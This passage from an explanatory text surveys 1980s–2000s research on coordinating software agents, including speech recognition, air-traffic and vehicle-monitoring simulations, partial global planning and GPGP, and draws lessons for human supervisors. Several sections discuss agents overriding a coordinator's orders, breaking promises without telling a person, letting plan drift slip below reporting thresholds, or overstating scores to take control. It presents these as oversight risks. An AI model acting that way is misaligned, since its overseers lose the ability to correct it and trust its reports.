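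The team tolerated these losses because it had several routes to the same answer. If a phrase hypothesis failed to arrive, the receiver could sometimes derive it from its own overlapping data or reach the same sentence through a different phrase. For example, if any one of three findings would settle a doubtful phrase, and each is sent in a separate message with an independent 50% chance of arriving, at least one will arrive 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). The agents also never waited for a particular message. They treated incoming hypotheses like their own and worked with whatever they had. But a supervisor who followed the team's work through its messages would have missed up to half of them, even when the final answer was right.

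Lesser and Corkill also described "murmuring", in which an agent repeats important information in case the earlier message got lost. Repetition takes up capacity on the channel, and the receiver must be able to recognize a repeat. The surveillance aircraft that Steeb and colleagues simulated show why. When an aircraft already held a belief of strength b₁ and received new evidence of strength b₂, it combined them as

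b₁ + (1 − b₁) × b₂.

This formula assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent. If an aircraft counted one report of strength 0.6 twice, its belief would rise to 0.84 even though it had learned nothing new, and a third copy would raise it to 0.936. A supervisor who sees several agents agree similarly needs to know whether they made separate observations or passed on the same one.

### Irrelevant and late messages

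The speech agents often sent information that was irrelevant, late or already known to the receiver. Some of this information was harmful. An agent with poor data could quickly produce a wrong hypothesis and send it to an agent on the right track, which then spent its time extending the wrong hypothesis. Lesser calls this distraction. *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network* (Corkill and Lesser, 1984) also describes how an agent that had found a good solution for its own segment went on producing worse alternatives, because it had no means of turning to new problems.

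Lesser attributes part of the trouble to the order in which agents do their tasks. In one example, the first agent's two best tasks have priority ratings of 95 and 90, while the second agent has one task rated 95 and two others, X at 50 and Y at 40. Both agents start with their 95-rated tasks. The second agent then picks X, but Y is the task that contributes to the final solution. The result of the first agent's 90-rated task would have lowered X to 40 and raised Y to 60.

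The first agent should therefore have done its 90-rated task first. This would have only slightly hurt its own work, and the second agent would have had the result in time. But to choose this order, the first agent would have needed to know what the second was about to decide.

### Choosing which aircraft replans

The RAND team studied air-traffic control before it simulated surveillance fleets. Cammarata, McArthur and Steeb published this work in 1983, and Steeb and colleagues report its results along with later findings on a fourth policy. Aircraft crossed a simulated airspace of 14 by 23 miles, entering at one of ten points on the border or from one of two airports. Each aircraft had its own agent, which planned its route and could sense only nearby aircraft.

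When planned routes would bring aircraft too close together, the agents involved had to resolve the conflict. If two aircraft both turned away, they might create a new collision course, so the agents first selected one of their number to replan. The others sent it their plans and kept to them. If the selected agent had spent long enough on the problem without success, and was not in imminent danger, it asked another agent to replan and sent its own partial plan as a constraint. The team compared three ways of making the selection:

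- **Shared convention.** Every agent applies the same fixed rule to the positions, headings and speeds that it senses. The agents need no messages to make the choice.
- **Least constrained.** The agents exchange a score that reflects how much freedom each has to change course. It takes account of nearby aircraft, remaining fuel, distance from the destination and message load.
- **Most knowledgeable, least committed.** The agents again exchange a score, but it favors an agent that knows a lot about the others' plans and whose own plan few others know.

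The team tested each policy on the same eight scenarios, which differed in the number of aircraft, their routes and the difficulty of the conflicts. The averages were as follows:

| Measure | Shared convention | Least constrained | Most knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent per aircraft | 10.9 | 28.6 | 28.2 |
| Separation errors per scenario | 4.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Computing time per aircraft (seconds) | 1,265 | 1,726 | 1,651 |
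| Fuel used (units) | 96 | 108 | 101 |

Selecting the least constrained aircraft took 2.6 times as many messages as the convention and reduced separation errors (near misses and collisions) by two-thirds. The most-knowledgeable policy used almost as many messages as the least-constrained policy but had 64% more errors. The number of errors therefore depended on what the agents used the messages to decide, as well as on how many they sent. The least constrained aircraft tended to be at the edge of a conflict, where it could find more ways out than an aircraft in the middle.

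The convention worked well in easy conflicts but soon failed with three or four aircraft. A team might therefore do well to use a convention for simple cases and negotiate only in crowded ones. The experiments tested each policy separately, not this combination.

### The rule against doing the unexpected

Steeb and colleagues sum up the idea behind the third policy as "Don't do the unexpected." If an aircraft changes its route after others have planned around it, their information becomes wrong. Under all three policies, an aircraft that successfully replanned had to send its new plan to every aircraft that had received the old one. If six aircraft know A's plan and only one knows B's, a change by A requires six updates and a change by B requires one.

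When the most-knowledgeable policy succeeded, it generally needed fewer of these updates than the other policies. Its solutions were also less likely to create new conflicts, because the agent that replanned knew many of the other routes. The team had worried about replanning cascades, in which an update leads its recipients to replan and send updates of their own. It saw a few under the least-constrained policy, but fewer than it had expected.

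The policy's weakness was concentrating knowledge in one agent. If that agent could not find a solution, it had to ask aircraft that knew little about the other routes, and in crowded airspace the result was often catastrophic. A supervisor who relies on one well-informed agent runs a similar risk, so keeping a second agent equally well informed may be worth the extra messages.

The rule also protects only what the other agents expect, which may differ from what the supervisor intended. If a team has drifted from the intended plan and its members have adjusted to each other, an agent that returns to that plan is acting unexpectedly. A supervisor who corrects one agent will therefore probably have to inform all the agents that had planned around its old behavior.

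### Separating the planner from the actor

The fourth RAND policy separated the jobs of working out a new plan and flying it, which the other policies gave to a single aircraft. The team called this "task sharing", using the term more narrowly than its general sense of passing work between agents. The agents negotiated once to choose a planner and once to choose the aircraft that would fly the plan. They chose the planner because it knew most about the surrounding traffic, and the aircraft because it had the most room to maneuver.

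Steeb and colleagues tested this policy later and on a limited scale, describing trends without giving figures. The policy was often effective when the jobs were easy to separate. However, it requires close coordination between agents, and it needs so many messages that it is a poor choice for costly or unreliable channels. It would also make a bad maneuver harder for a supervisor to investigate, because the aircraft that changed course would be following another agent's plan.

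### Asking for information or volunteering it

The RAND team compared two ways of starting an exchange by counting the messages a surveillance fleet of N aircraft needs to choose a new leader. In a "demand" protocol, a follower reports a problem to the leader, which asks every other aircraft how suitable it is to lead. They reply, and the leader announces the choice. This takes 1 + 3(N − 1) messages, or 3N − 2. In a "volunteer" protocol, the aircraft send each other their suitability scores without waiting for a request, and the first aircraft to have all the scores announces the new leader. By the team's count, this takes at least (N² + 3N − 4)/2 messages.

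Both protocols need seven messages with three aircraft, but with ten, the demand protocol needs 28 and the volunteer protocol 63. However, the demand protocol takes at least one extra round and is vulnerable to losing the leader. For other kinds of information, Steeb and colleagues thought volunteering would need fewer messages, provided the sender knew accurately what the recipient needed.

Agents and their supervisor face the same choice. A supervisor who gets information only by asking can limit the number of messages, but will not hear about changes they had no reason to ask about. If the agents volunteer information instead, they need to know what matters to the supervisor.

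### Standing responsibilities in place of messages

Agents need to exchange fewer messages if they know in advance who is responsible for what. The Massachusetts group pursued this idea with a simulator called the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed. Lesser explains that the group built it partly because further speech experiments would have required major changes to Hearsay-II.

Corkill and Lesser (1983), in *The Use of Meta-Level Control for Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving*, named this approach meta-level control. It guides how each agent controls its own work. In the testbed, it took the form of an organizational structure that set out in general terms who handled which information, who communicated with whom and whose requests carried authority. Each agent then decided for itself what to do from moment to moment.

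An agent in the testbed keeps its standing responsibilities in a data structure called the organizational blackboard. Some entries record how important it is for the agent to produce hypotheses about a particular area, time or type of vehicle, and others how important it is to send hypotheses and goals to particular agents, or to accept them. In a simple hierarchy, for example, the "worker" agents know from the start which "integrating" agent will combine their results, so they do not have to negotiate this each time they find something. Each worker still decides what is worth sending.

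Corkill and Lesser set three conditions for a successful coordination policy:

- **Coverage:** at least one agent's activities include each part of the problem.
- **Connectivity:** the agents interact in a way that lets them combine their parts into a complete solution.
- **Capability:** the agents can achieve both within the available communication and computing power.

They also warned that coordination must not use more resources than it saves. They thought even a small network would use far more resources working out the best detailed schedule for every agent than it would gain by following it. They therefore aimed for acceptable performance. They cite the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who compared finding the best solution to searching a haystack for its sharpest needle, which is much harder than finding one sharp enough to sew with.

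Corkill and Lesser describe the organizational structure as a high-level strategic plan, and it is the closest thing these early networks had to a written plan. A supervisor could use it to check, before work starts, whether every area has an assigned agent. But the assignment doesn't show that the agent is still covering its area later, so agents may need to send occasional progress reports, which would offset some of the reduction in messages.

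Responsibilities can also go out of date. Some workers may become overloaded while others are idle, or the integrating agent may receive more reports than it can handle. Corkill and Lesser considered two ways for a network to reorganize itself, which was still a research goal in 1984. It could choose from a "cookbook" that pairs known situations with prepared structures, or it could use general knowledge about organizations to devise a new structure. The cookbook would be easier to supervise, because a person could approve each structure in advance. A network that devised its own might assign responsibilities in a way the supervisor had never considered.

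Their 1984 article explains the design and the testbed, and it supports the idea as a workable way to organize agents, but it does not measure how many messages a given set of responsibilities saves.

### Trading messages for computation

Corkill and Lesser report that their work on speech, vehicle monitoring and traffic lights confirmed that agents can communicate less by exchanging partial results. But according to Lesser, each agent may then have to keep several competing interpretations, fill gaps with plausible assumptions, and reconsider earlier decisions when new information arrives.

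However, messages also require computation. The sender has to select and package the information, and the receiver has to fit it into what it already knows. Lesser points out that this work is needed even when the network is fast. The RAND results are consistent with this, since the least-constrained policy sent more messages than the convention and used 36% more computing time. Whenever an aircraft learned another's plan, it had to check that plan for conflicts with its own.

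Extra computation can replace a message only if the agent's own data are good enough. Lesser gives an example in which agents A and B track aircraft across neighboring areas. A's sensor misses two signals from a real aircraft but picks up reflected sounds nearby. The most credible interpretation of A's data joins the first part of the real track to the reflections, producing a "ghost" track. More computation on the same data would not give A a good reason to reject this track.

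B has the next part of the real track. When B sends this to A, A can assume its own sensor missed two signals and attach its first three points to B's track. B's data also help A identify the remaining sounds as reflections of that aircraft, and A's points make B more certain of the track. Neither agent's original map was right, so a supervisor could not have found the correct answer by choosing the more reliable agent or by joining the two maps.

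### Limits of the experiments

The speech experiment used only three agents, and the surveillance fleets had three and later five aircraft. Even the increase to five caused a new problem, because the aircraft often had no direct link to each other and had to pass messages through intermediaries. Corkill and Lesser saw coordination problems even in small networks and expected them to be crucial in networks of tens or hundreds of agents, but the speech and surveillance experiments did not test networks that large.

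The tasks were also artificial. Steeb and colleagues call their air-traffic studies rudimentary, and eight hand-built scenarios cannot represent the full range of real traffic. Every message in them arrived intact, so the results do not show how well the policies would work if messages were lost. If two aircraft failed to receive each other's scores, both might change course or neither might. The speech experiment does not answer this question, because its agents could recover from a wrong hypothesis by revising it.

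Simulated time did not reflect all the computing time the agents needed to make decisions. At 250 miles an hour, an aircraft would cross the 23-mile length of the airspace in less than six minutes, but even under the quickest policy, the simulation used about 21 minutes of computing time per aircraft. On the computers of the time, the agents would probably have been too slow to guide real aircraft, however few messages they needed.

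The agents were also honest. Each reported its plans and scores as its program calculated them, and the others had no reason to check. An agent that overstated its freedom to maneuver, by mistake or deliberately, could have taken control of the replanning, and the selection procedure would not have detected the overstatement.

Steeb and colleagues at RAND planned to add a human operator who would supervise the fleet or take direct control of one aircraft. They had already concluded that this operator would need at least three displays. One would list what each agent was doing, and another would compare the agents' pictures of the situation and highlight the differences. The third would animate how each aircraft's plans and assumptions would play out. The team expected researchers to still be working on a suitable interface well after solving the mechanics of communication and planning between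 agents.

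## Simulations of agents that share summaries of their plans

In the speech experiments, an agent could not put its tasks in the most helpful order because it did not know what its teammate would do next. Partial global planning addresses this by having agents exchange short summaries of their plans. Edmund Durfee and Victor Lesser developed the method at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s, and their 1991 article *Partial Global Planning* describes it in full. They tested it on simulated vehicle monitoring with no human supervising the agents, so its lessons for supervisors are again inferences.

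### From local plans to a shared picture

The agents in the earlier simulations chose one action at a time by its rating, so they had no plans to send. Durfee and Lesser gave each agent a planner. The method then works in eight steps:

1. Each agent groups its sensor data into possible vehicle tracks and forms a local plan for working them out. It sketches all the major steps but fills in the details only for the next few actions, since later ones may change.
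2. It summarizes the plan. The summary gives the goal, the order of the major steps, and an estimate of when each step will finish and what it will produce. It leaves out the individual processing actions.
3. It sends the summary to the agents that the team's organization names. These may be all the other agents, one coordinator, or the next agent in a ring.
4. An agent that receives summaries compares their goals. If two agents are following tracks that could belong to the same vehicle, it treats their goals as parts of a larger one.
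5. It merges the plans for this larger goal into a partial global plan, which is its own picture of how the agents' local plans fit together.
6. It reorders the steps so that the agents duplicate less work and produce the results that others need sooner.
7. It plans which agent should send which result to whom, and when, so that the pieces of track come together.
8. The agents adjust their local plans and start work. They revise their plans as data and messages arrive, and send a new summary when a plan has changed by more than a set tolerance.

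The sixth step can save a lot of time. Suppose a vehicle crosses from agent 1's area into agent 2's. Agent 1 has three stretches of track to analyze, each taking 4 units of time, and plans to start with the earliest. Agent 2 has noisy data that it cannot interpret until it learns where the vehicle entered its area, and it then needs 8 units to do so. If agent 1 keeps to its order, agent 2 can't start until time 12 and finishes at 20, ignoring message delays. If agent 1 instead analyzes its last stretch first, which adds no work for it, agent 2 can start at time 4 and both finish at 12.

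The agent searches for a better order by hill climbing, which improves a plan through small changes. It rates each step on factors such as how much the result would help other agents and whether another agent will produce the same result. It swaps two of an agent's steps if this raises the total rating, and continues until no swap helps. Ten steps have 3,628,800 possible orders but only 45 pairs to swap, so this is much faster than trying every order. However, the agent may stop at an order that no single swap can improve even though a better order exists.

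The seventh step uses a similar shortcut. The agent finds the two partial results that some agent could combine soonest, plans the exchange needed to combine them, and then repeats the search with the combined result. For example, if three agents will have their partial results ready at times 4, 6 and 12, the first sends its result to the second, which combines the two at time 6 and sends the combined result to the third.

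Each agent acts without waiting for the others to confirm that they see the situation the same way. A tracking agent can do this safely, unlike the two generals, because a mistaken step usually wastes only time. In a lateral organization, each agent builds its own partial global plan and uses it to change only its own activities. Lesser, Decker and colleagues (2004) explain in *Evolution of the GPGP/TÆMS Domain-Independent Coordination Framework* that the method assumed agents with similar information would arrive at the same plan. It had no other way to resolve inconsistent plans, which could arise when agents coordinated with partly different groups.

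For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 both cover a border area. Agent 2 has heard that agent 3 needs help elsewhere, so it leaves the border to agent 1. Agent 1 has not heard this and leaves the border to agent 2. Each is following a sensible team plan in which the other covers the border. A supervisor who looked at only one agent's partial global plan would find nothing wrong, but one who compared the two would see that neither agent is covering the border.

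A supervisor would learn more from the summaries than from a list of the agents' standing responsibilities, because the summaries show what each agent plans to do next. But they do not show whether an agent is respecting the supervisor's limits on its methods, unless the designer adds this information.

### Authority as a weight

In partial global planning, one organization assigns the tracking work and a separate one governs how agents exchange plans. Agents can therefore share results as equals while one of them coordinates their plans. The planning organization also sets how much authority each agent has over the others.

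An agent gives more weight to plans from a coordinator with high authority, but still compares them with its own local plan. Suppose the agent multiplies a received plan's rating by the sender's authority. A coordinator with an authority of 1.5 tells the agent to continue a track in area A and rates this plan at 50, so the agent counts it as 75. The agent has discovered that the track in A was reflected noise and has found a strong track in area B. It rates its own plan to follow the track in B at 80, so it keeps that plan. If the coordinator's authority were 2, its plan would count as 100 and the agent would keep following the false track.

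This freedom protects the team from stale orders. A coordinator works from summaries, and the situation may change after an agent sends its summary and before it receives an order. But the agent makes the same comparison when the order is up to date. If it overrates its own plan, it may override a correct order while following its rules exactly.

A supervisor therefore needs to know whether the agents weigh an instruction against their own plans or treat it as a fixed limit. Weighing suits instructions about priorities, where an agent may have newer information than the supervisor. It does not suit prohibitions, because an agent could break one if its local plan seemed attractive enough. An agent that keeps its own plan should also report that and explain why, so the supervisor can tell whether it corrected an outdated instruction or overrode a good one.

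### Four agents in four arrangements

Exchanging plans takes messages but can save time. Suppose a team of four agents would need these times and messages under different arrangements, with time in arbitrary units:

| Exchange of plans | Time to solution | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 17 |
| Ring | 62 | 31 |
| Central | 48 | 52 |
| Lateral | 46 | 59 |

In this example, exchanging plans laterally cuts the solution time by 43% but takes about three and a half times as many messages. The central organization is almost as fast and uses seven fewer messages. The ring is slower because a plan has to pass through several agents before every agent has seen it, but it uses far fewer messages.

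The best arrangement depends on how much weight messages are given relative to time. If a message counts as much as c units of time, the combined total is 81 + 17c without any exchange of plans, 62 + 31c for the ring, 48 + 52c for the central organization and 46 + 59c for the lateral one. The lateral organization has the lowest total when c is below about 0.29, the central organization from there up to about 0.67, and the ring from there up to about 1.36. Above that, these agents would do better not to exchange plans. A supervisor who had to read every message might give messages much more weight than the agents would.

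Simulated solution times can also leave out part of the work. Decker and Lesser (1995), in *Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms*, point out that in the original work on partial global planning, an external oracle decided when the agents had finished. Without an oracle, a real team would need extra time, and perhaps extra messages, to establish that its map was complete.

### Larger teams and hierarchies

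In a lateral organization of ten agents, each agent receives the other nine agents' plans and works out how they fit together, so the team repeats much of the same reasoning ten times. A coordinator does this reasoning once and sends out the result, but it has to consider all the plans at once. In a hierarchy, several coordinators each handle a smaller group.

The number of messages also grows at different rates. If each of n agents sends its summary once to every other agent, that takes n(n − 1) messages. If one agent acts as coordinator, it receives n − 1 summaries and sends back n − 1 plans, for a total of 2(n − 1) messages.

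| Agents | All tell all | Through one coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 18 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 198 |
| 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 19,998 |

A broadcast channel would reduce the transmissions in the first column to n, but each agent would still have to read and use n − 1 summaries. The figures also cover only one round, and the agents may need many if the situation changes quickly.

With 10,000 agents, a single coordinator would have to read 9,999 summaries in each round. If 10,000 working agents were instead divided into groups of 100, with a coordinator for each group and one more at the top, each group coordinator would read 100 summaries and the top coordinator would receive 100 messages. The total number of messages would still be only about 20,200.

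This helps the top coordinator only if the group coordinators condense what they pass on. If they passed on every detail, the top coordinator's 100 messages would contain 10,000 plans. A human supervisor who spent ten seconds on each plan would need almost 28 hours to read them, compared with about 17 minutes to read 100 group summaries at the same pace.

However, each extra layer of summarizing could hide a conflict between agents in different groups. It could also hide plan drift, since a group coordinator may report that an area is covered without mentioning that its agents have changed how they cover it.

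### A general language for tasks

Durfee and Lesser designed partial global planning for vehicle monitoring. Its agents exchanged complete schedules at one fixed level of detail. Decker and Lesser's version, generalized partial global planning (GPGP), can coordinate other kinds of work. Its agents promise each other particular results. Each agent has a scheduler, which chooses the agent's actions and when to take them, and a separate coordination module, which makes the promises and gives them to the scheduler as constraints.

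The agents describe their work in a language called TÆMS, short for Task Analysis, Environment Modeling, and Simulation. Each description has a task group with a deadline at the top, tasks and subtasks below it, and methods at the bottom. Methods are the actions that an agent can carry out. A method can be a computation or something a person does, such as taking an X-ray.

Each completed method earns a number called quality, and a rule determines how quality adds up. Under the "min" rule, a task is only as good as its worst part. If its three parts have qualities of 45, 40 and 0, the task earns 0, so the agents need to do all of them. Under the "max" rule, the same task earns 45, and one good part is enough. If Q(R, D(R)) is the quality of task group R at its deadline D(R), the team tries to maximize

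Σ Q(R, D(R)),

where the sum covers all task groups.

TÆMS also records how one agent's work affects another's. Its hard relationships, such as "enables", are like Jennings's strong dependence, where one task needs another's result. Its soft relationships, such as "facilitates", are like weak dependence, where the result helps but isn't required. In one of Decker and Lesser's examples of a soft relationship, a result from agent B cuts the time agent A needs for a method from 5 units to 2.5 and raises the method's quality from 100 to 150.

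The description may differ from the plan an agent uses internally. Lesser, Decker and colleagues (1998) explain in *Evolution of the GPGP Domain-Independent Coordination Framework* that they at first expected agents to reason in TÆMS directly but came to treat it as an abstract model of the agents' problem solving. A supervisor who relied on these descriptions would also need some assurance that they matched what the agents were doing.

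### Five ways to coordinate

Decker and Lesser divided coordination into five mechanisms, which a designer can switch on or off separately:

- Agents exchange their views of the tasks. They can share everything, nothing, or only the tasks that affect another agent.
- Agents send results. They can send all of them, only those they have promised, or those plus the final result of each task group.
- When several agents could carry out the same method, one of them does it and sends the others the result.
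- When one agent's result is essential to another's task, the first agent promises to deliver it by a certain time.
- When the result would only be helpful, the agent makes a similar promise but can break it more easily.

Before making a promise, an agent checks that the work fits its own schedule. It also allows for the time a message takes to arrive, so if it plans to finish by time 7 and a message takes one unit, it promises the result for time 8.

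An agent may later break the promise if it expects this to increase the team's total quality. The 2004 article by Lesser and colleagues gives an example with three agents, A, B and C. A has one task that takes 5 time units and would help B, and another that takes 6 and would help C. B's own task takes 5 units and C's takes 4, and both are due by time 10. A meets B first and promises that by time 5 it will finish the task that helps B, so that B can use the result and finish on time.

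A then meets C and learns that its help would be worth more to C than to B. It cannot help both, because the two tasks together would take 11 units. It therefore breaks its promise to B, which gets no help, and does C's task first, finishing at time 6 and leaving C exactly the 4 units it needs. Only A has seen everyone's tasks, and C knows nothing about B's.

This is the right decision if the quality figures reflect everything that matters. But suppose the supervisor wanted B's work to come first because of a promise to a client, and nobody included this in the figures. A would tell B about the change, as the procedure requires, and all three agents would have acted correctly. The supervisor would not find out unless the procedure also required A to report broken promises to a person.

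Decker and Lesser found that one broken promise generally did not lead to many others in their simulations. They suggest three reasons: agents break less important promises first, their schedulers can often find another way to do the work, and they have to act before their deadlines, so they cannot keep rearranging their schedules. They had not yet analyzed this effect in detail.

GPGP also protects a shared goal less than joint intention does. Lesser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may know it has a part in a shared goal and still choose other work. If its part was critical, its teammates' efforts are wasted. This was not a serious problem in the experiments, partly because the agents' tasks often depended on each other. When one agent dropped its part, another would discover that it could not do its own and would drop that too. But the agents did not always tell each other when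 a task became less valuable, because that would have taken too many messages.

### Testing the mechanisms

Decker and Lesser tested GPGP on 300 randomly generated problems. They compared agents that used all five mechanisms with a central scheduler, and with uncoordinated agents that simply broadcast all their results. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each did better:

| Comparison | GPGP better | Alternative better | Same |
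|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, against the central scheduler | 7% | 57% | 36% |
| Quality, against uncoordinated agents | 21% | 8% | 71% |
| Amount of work, against uncoordinated agents | 72% | 12% | 16% |

On average, the GPGP agents achieved 85% of the quality of the central scheduler and 1.14 times the quality of the uncoordinated agents. The central scheduler had an advantage because it was given a complete view of the problem at the start, nothing changed while the agents worked, and the problems were small enough for it to solve. The conditions also favored the uncoordinated agents, since deadlines were loose and only 20% of tasks used the min rule. Under these conditions, coordination helped mainly by keeping agents from repeating each other's work.

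The value of each mechanism depended on the problem. Decker and Lesser compared teams of four agents with and without the mechanism for helpful but inessential results in 234 trials. Quality was the same in 132 trials. Teams that used the mechanism did better in enough of the other 102 that chance was very unlikely to explain the difference.

Another 250 trials varied the share of tasks that used the min rule. As this share rose, so did the advantage of agents that made promises over agents that only broadcast results. This makes sense because a min task earns nothing if one part is missing, while a max task can succeed with any one part. A supervisor might likewise let agents work independently when any one good answer will do, and require firm promises when every part is necessary.

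Decker and Lesser tried a sixth mechanism, in which agents that could do the same task compared their workloads and the least busy one took it. This rarely made much difference when the work was spread fairly evenly, but it was more likely to help the team finish sooner when some agents started with much more work than others.

The first two mechanisms have three settings each and the other three can be on or off, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations. Decker and Lesser ran all of them in 63 different environments and found that the combinations fell into five broad styles. "Balanced" agents used every mechanism, and "tough" agents made no promises about results that would be helpful but not essential. "Myopic" agents made promises without exchanging views of their tasks, "simple" agents only broadcast results, and "mute" agents sent nothing.

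Agents in the balanced group sent slightly more messages than average, did far less work and achieved above-average quality. The mute group did more work and achieved lower quality, but finished slightly sooner. Balanced and tough agents did not differ significantly in quality, though only half of the experiments included any of the helpful relationships that distinguish them.

Lesser and colleagues conclude that no single coordination strategy suits every task environment. A procedure that worked well for one project may be too elaborate or too loose for the next, so a supervisor would have to find out how much the agents' tasks depend on each other before deciding what they should report.

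### Later versions and remaining limits

Later versions of GPGP also considered how likely an agent was to keep a promise. Lesser and colleagues describe an agent X that promises agent Y a result by time 160. X's task has an 80% chance of success, but it depends on an earlier task that has a 70% chance and finishes at time 80. The promise therefore has a 56% chance of success, and Y could learn as early as time 80 that it has failed. Y can use this information to prepare an alternative, and a supervisor could use it to decide which promises to check and when.

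Another addition lets agents limit whom they coordinate with. Suppose an agent can get a part from any of three suppliers, and one of them has done well before. The agent can save messages by removing the other two from its working view, while keeping them in a fuller record. If the chosen supplier then fails, a diagnosis program can compare the working view with the fuller record to check whether the agent removed a link it needed. A supervisor's monitor could make the same comparison.

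Two later tests compared GPGP-style coordination with an optimal plan. In a simulation of teams servicing aircraft, the agents achieved at least 98% of the optimal result in about a tenth of the time a central scheduler needed. In a two-agent problem, the agents achieved 96% and communicated significantly less than separate agents would have needed to when following the optimal plan. Both problems had to be simple enough for the researchers to calculate the optimum, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

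Lesser and colleagues describe GPGP as a framework for small teams, and most of its mechanisms deal with two agents at a time. No single version of GPGP included all the additions, and the researchers had not done the experiments needed to understand how the different kinds of coordination overhead affect each other. The original mechanisms also assume that agents do not lie and believe what they are told. An agent can still mislead its teammates by accident, because it can report only what it believes, and that may be wrong.

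Decker and Lesser thought the approach could also help people coordinate. A coordination module could suggest commitments to a person and report those that others had made. The person could then decide on each commitment before making it, which the automatic version does not allow. But this person is a team member managing their own schedule. A supervisor of the whole team would have to follow the commitments between all of its members.

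## Simulations of replanning that spreads from agent to agent

In a replanning cascade, one agent's change of plan makes others change theirs, and the changes may eventually reach the first agent again. Decker and Lesser saw little of this in their GPGP simulations, but cascades are harder to avoid when conditions keep changing while the agents work.

### How a cascade starts

Maheswaran and Szekely (2008), in *Criticality Metrics for Distributed Plan and Schedule Management*, give an example with four agents that have to evaluate a system. Agent A will run experiments, B will analyze the results, and C and D will hold a review meeting at 9 a.m. Then the plan starts to go wrong:

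1. A's experiments fail because of a hardware error.
2. B runs the experiments on its own hardware. They take longer than expected, so B can no longer finish the analysis before the deadline.
3. C can do the analysis faster and takes it over, but this means missing the 9 a.m. meeting.
4. C and D move the meeting to 4 p.m.

One failure has changed the plans of three other agents, including D, which was not involved in the experiments. If A had planned to use the meeting room at 4 p.m., the cascade would have returned to A and might have started again.

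Every change in this cascade was necessary to keep the team from failing, but the cascade may still have taken the team away from the intended plan. If the supervisor needed the review for a decision at noon, a 4 p.m. meeting was useless, even though the agents completed every task.

### Traffic lights that keep changing

Some cascades never settle. Lesser and Corkill's 1981 article also covers experiments with distributed traffic lights, in which agents adjusted their settings in response to their neighbors'. The centralized version of the program worked through the lights in a global order, which turned out to be essential. Agents that adjusted locally had no such order and needed extra measures to keep their settings from oscillating.

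An invented example shows how oscillation can arise. Traffic lights A and B are on a one-way street and repeat a 60-second cycle, each controlled by its own agent. Traffic flows best if B turns green 20 seconds after A, but both now turn green at second 0. If both agents correct the gap at the same moment, B moves to second 20 and A moves to second 40 of the previous cycle. The gap is now 40 seconds, so both agents correct it again and return their lights to second 0. They could repeat this forever, although each correction would have been right if the other light had stayed put.

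The agents can avoid this by taking turns, or by each making only half of the correction. But taking turns does not always help. Suppose three lights on a one-way loop each have a 60-second cycle, and each should turn green 25 seconds after the one before. A turns green at second 0, so B moves to 25 and C to 50. A should then move to 75, which is second 15 of the next cycle, so B has to move again, and then C. The three gaps add up to 75 seconds, which is not a multiple of 60, so some light will always need to change.

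A global order ends the process by setting each light once. A, B and C stay at 0, 25 and 50, and the gap between C and A is 10 seconds instead of 25. No agent on the loop can tell from its own street that one gap has to be wrong, or decide which street should have it. A supervisor could make that decision in advance. A monitor could also look for agents that keep revising the same setting, which may mean their goals conflict.

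### Thresholds and slack

Partial global planning has two ways to keep small changes from spreading. One is the deviation threshold, which sets how far an agent's plan may change before it must tell the others. Suppose agent A has promised agent B a result at time 20 and the threshold is 3 units. If A expects to finish at time 22, it sends nothing, and B waits for 2 units. If A expects to finish at 25, it tells B, which can do other work in the meantime.

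The drawback is that the agents' beliefs about each other become outdated. B still expects the result at time 20 after A knows that it won't arrive then. With a higher threshold, the agents send fewer messages and revise their plans less often, but they waste more time waiting for late results or preparing for events that will not happen.

The other remedy is slack, which is spare time built into a plan step. If A expects to need 17 units, it can promise its result at time 20, so that a delay of up to 3 units doesn't affect B. But five such steps in a row take 100 units instead of 85, even if nothing goes wrong. The two remedies work best together, because a threshold of 3 does little harm if every agent that depends on A can start 3 units late without breaking its own promises.

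Durfee and Lesser (1988), in *Predictability Versus Responsiveness*, describe how agents must be predictable enough for others to plan around them but responsive enough to deal with surprises. When a plan changes, an agent has to decide whether reworking the partial global plan is worth the time and effort, or the team would do better to carry on predictably with a slightly outdated one. Durfee and Lesser tried different balances in a simulated network and showed that the balance affected how the agents behaved. Their framework lets a designer adjust the balance to suit the task.

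Thresholds can also hide plan drift. Suppose an agent postpones its finishing time by 2 units at each revision and compares each new plan only with the previous one. With a threshold of 3, it never sends a notice, even after ten revisions have made it 20 units late. If it instead compares each new plan with the last one it announced, it sends a notice at the second revision, when the difference reaches 4. But each announced plan becomes the new baseline, so over many notices the team can still move far from the intended plan even though its members keep each other informed.

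Deviations by different agents can add up too. Suppose ten agents each have a budget of 100 and may exceed it by up to 5 without telling anyone. If each overspends by 4, the team exceeds its total budget by 40 without any agent reporting it. A supervisor therefore needs to check the team's work against the intended plan, including its totals, as well as read the notices that agents send each other.

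### A simple model of how far changes spread

A simplified model, offered here only as an illustration, shows why thresholds and slack can have a large effect. Suppose each change of plan reaches k other agents, and each of them has to replan with probability p. The first change then causes kp further changes on average, those cause (kp)² more, and so on. If kp is below 1, the average number of changed plans, including the first, is

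1 + kp + (kp)² + … = 1/(1 − kp).

With four dependents for each agent, the averages are:

| Chance that a dependent must replan (p) | kp | Average number of changed plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 25 |

Halving p from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the average cascade by two-thirds. Slack lowers p because more agents can absorb a late result without replanning. A threshold lowers the chance of spreading by keeping some changes from reaching other agents. A team can also lower k by assigning the replanning to an agent whose plan few others know, as some aircraft did in the RAND air-traffic simulations.

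Cascades vary widely in size around these averages. With k = 4 and p = 0.2, about 41% of first changes affect no other agent (0.8⁴), but the standard deviation of the cascade's size is about 9 plans. A supervisor who watched a few small cascades might conclude that the team was stable and soon afterward see a much larger one.

At kp = 1 or more, the average is infinite in an unlimited network, and a cascade can spread throughout a real one. With k = 4 and p = 0.3, about 60% of cascades still die out, and the rest grow until no agents are left to affect.

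The model assumes that agents replan independently and that a cascade never returns to an agent it has already reached. Real teams often break both assumptions. One shared deadline may force many agents to replan together, and the traffic lights on the loop would keep changing even though each affects only one other light. The model therefore helps explain what makes cascades grow, but a supervisor could not use it to predict the size of a particular cascade.

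### Other ways to contain a cascade

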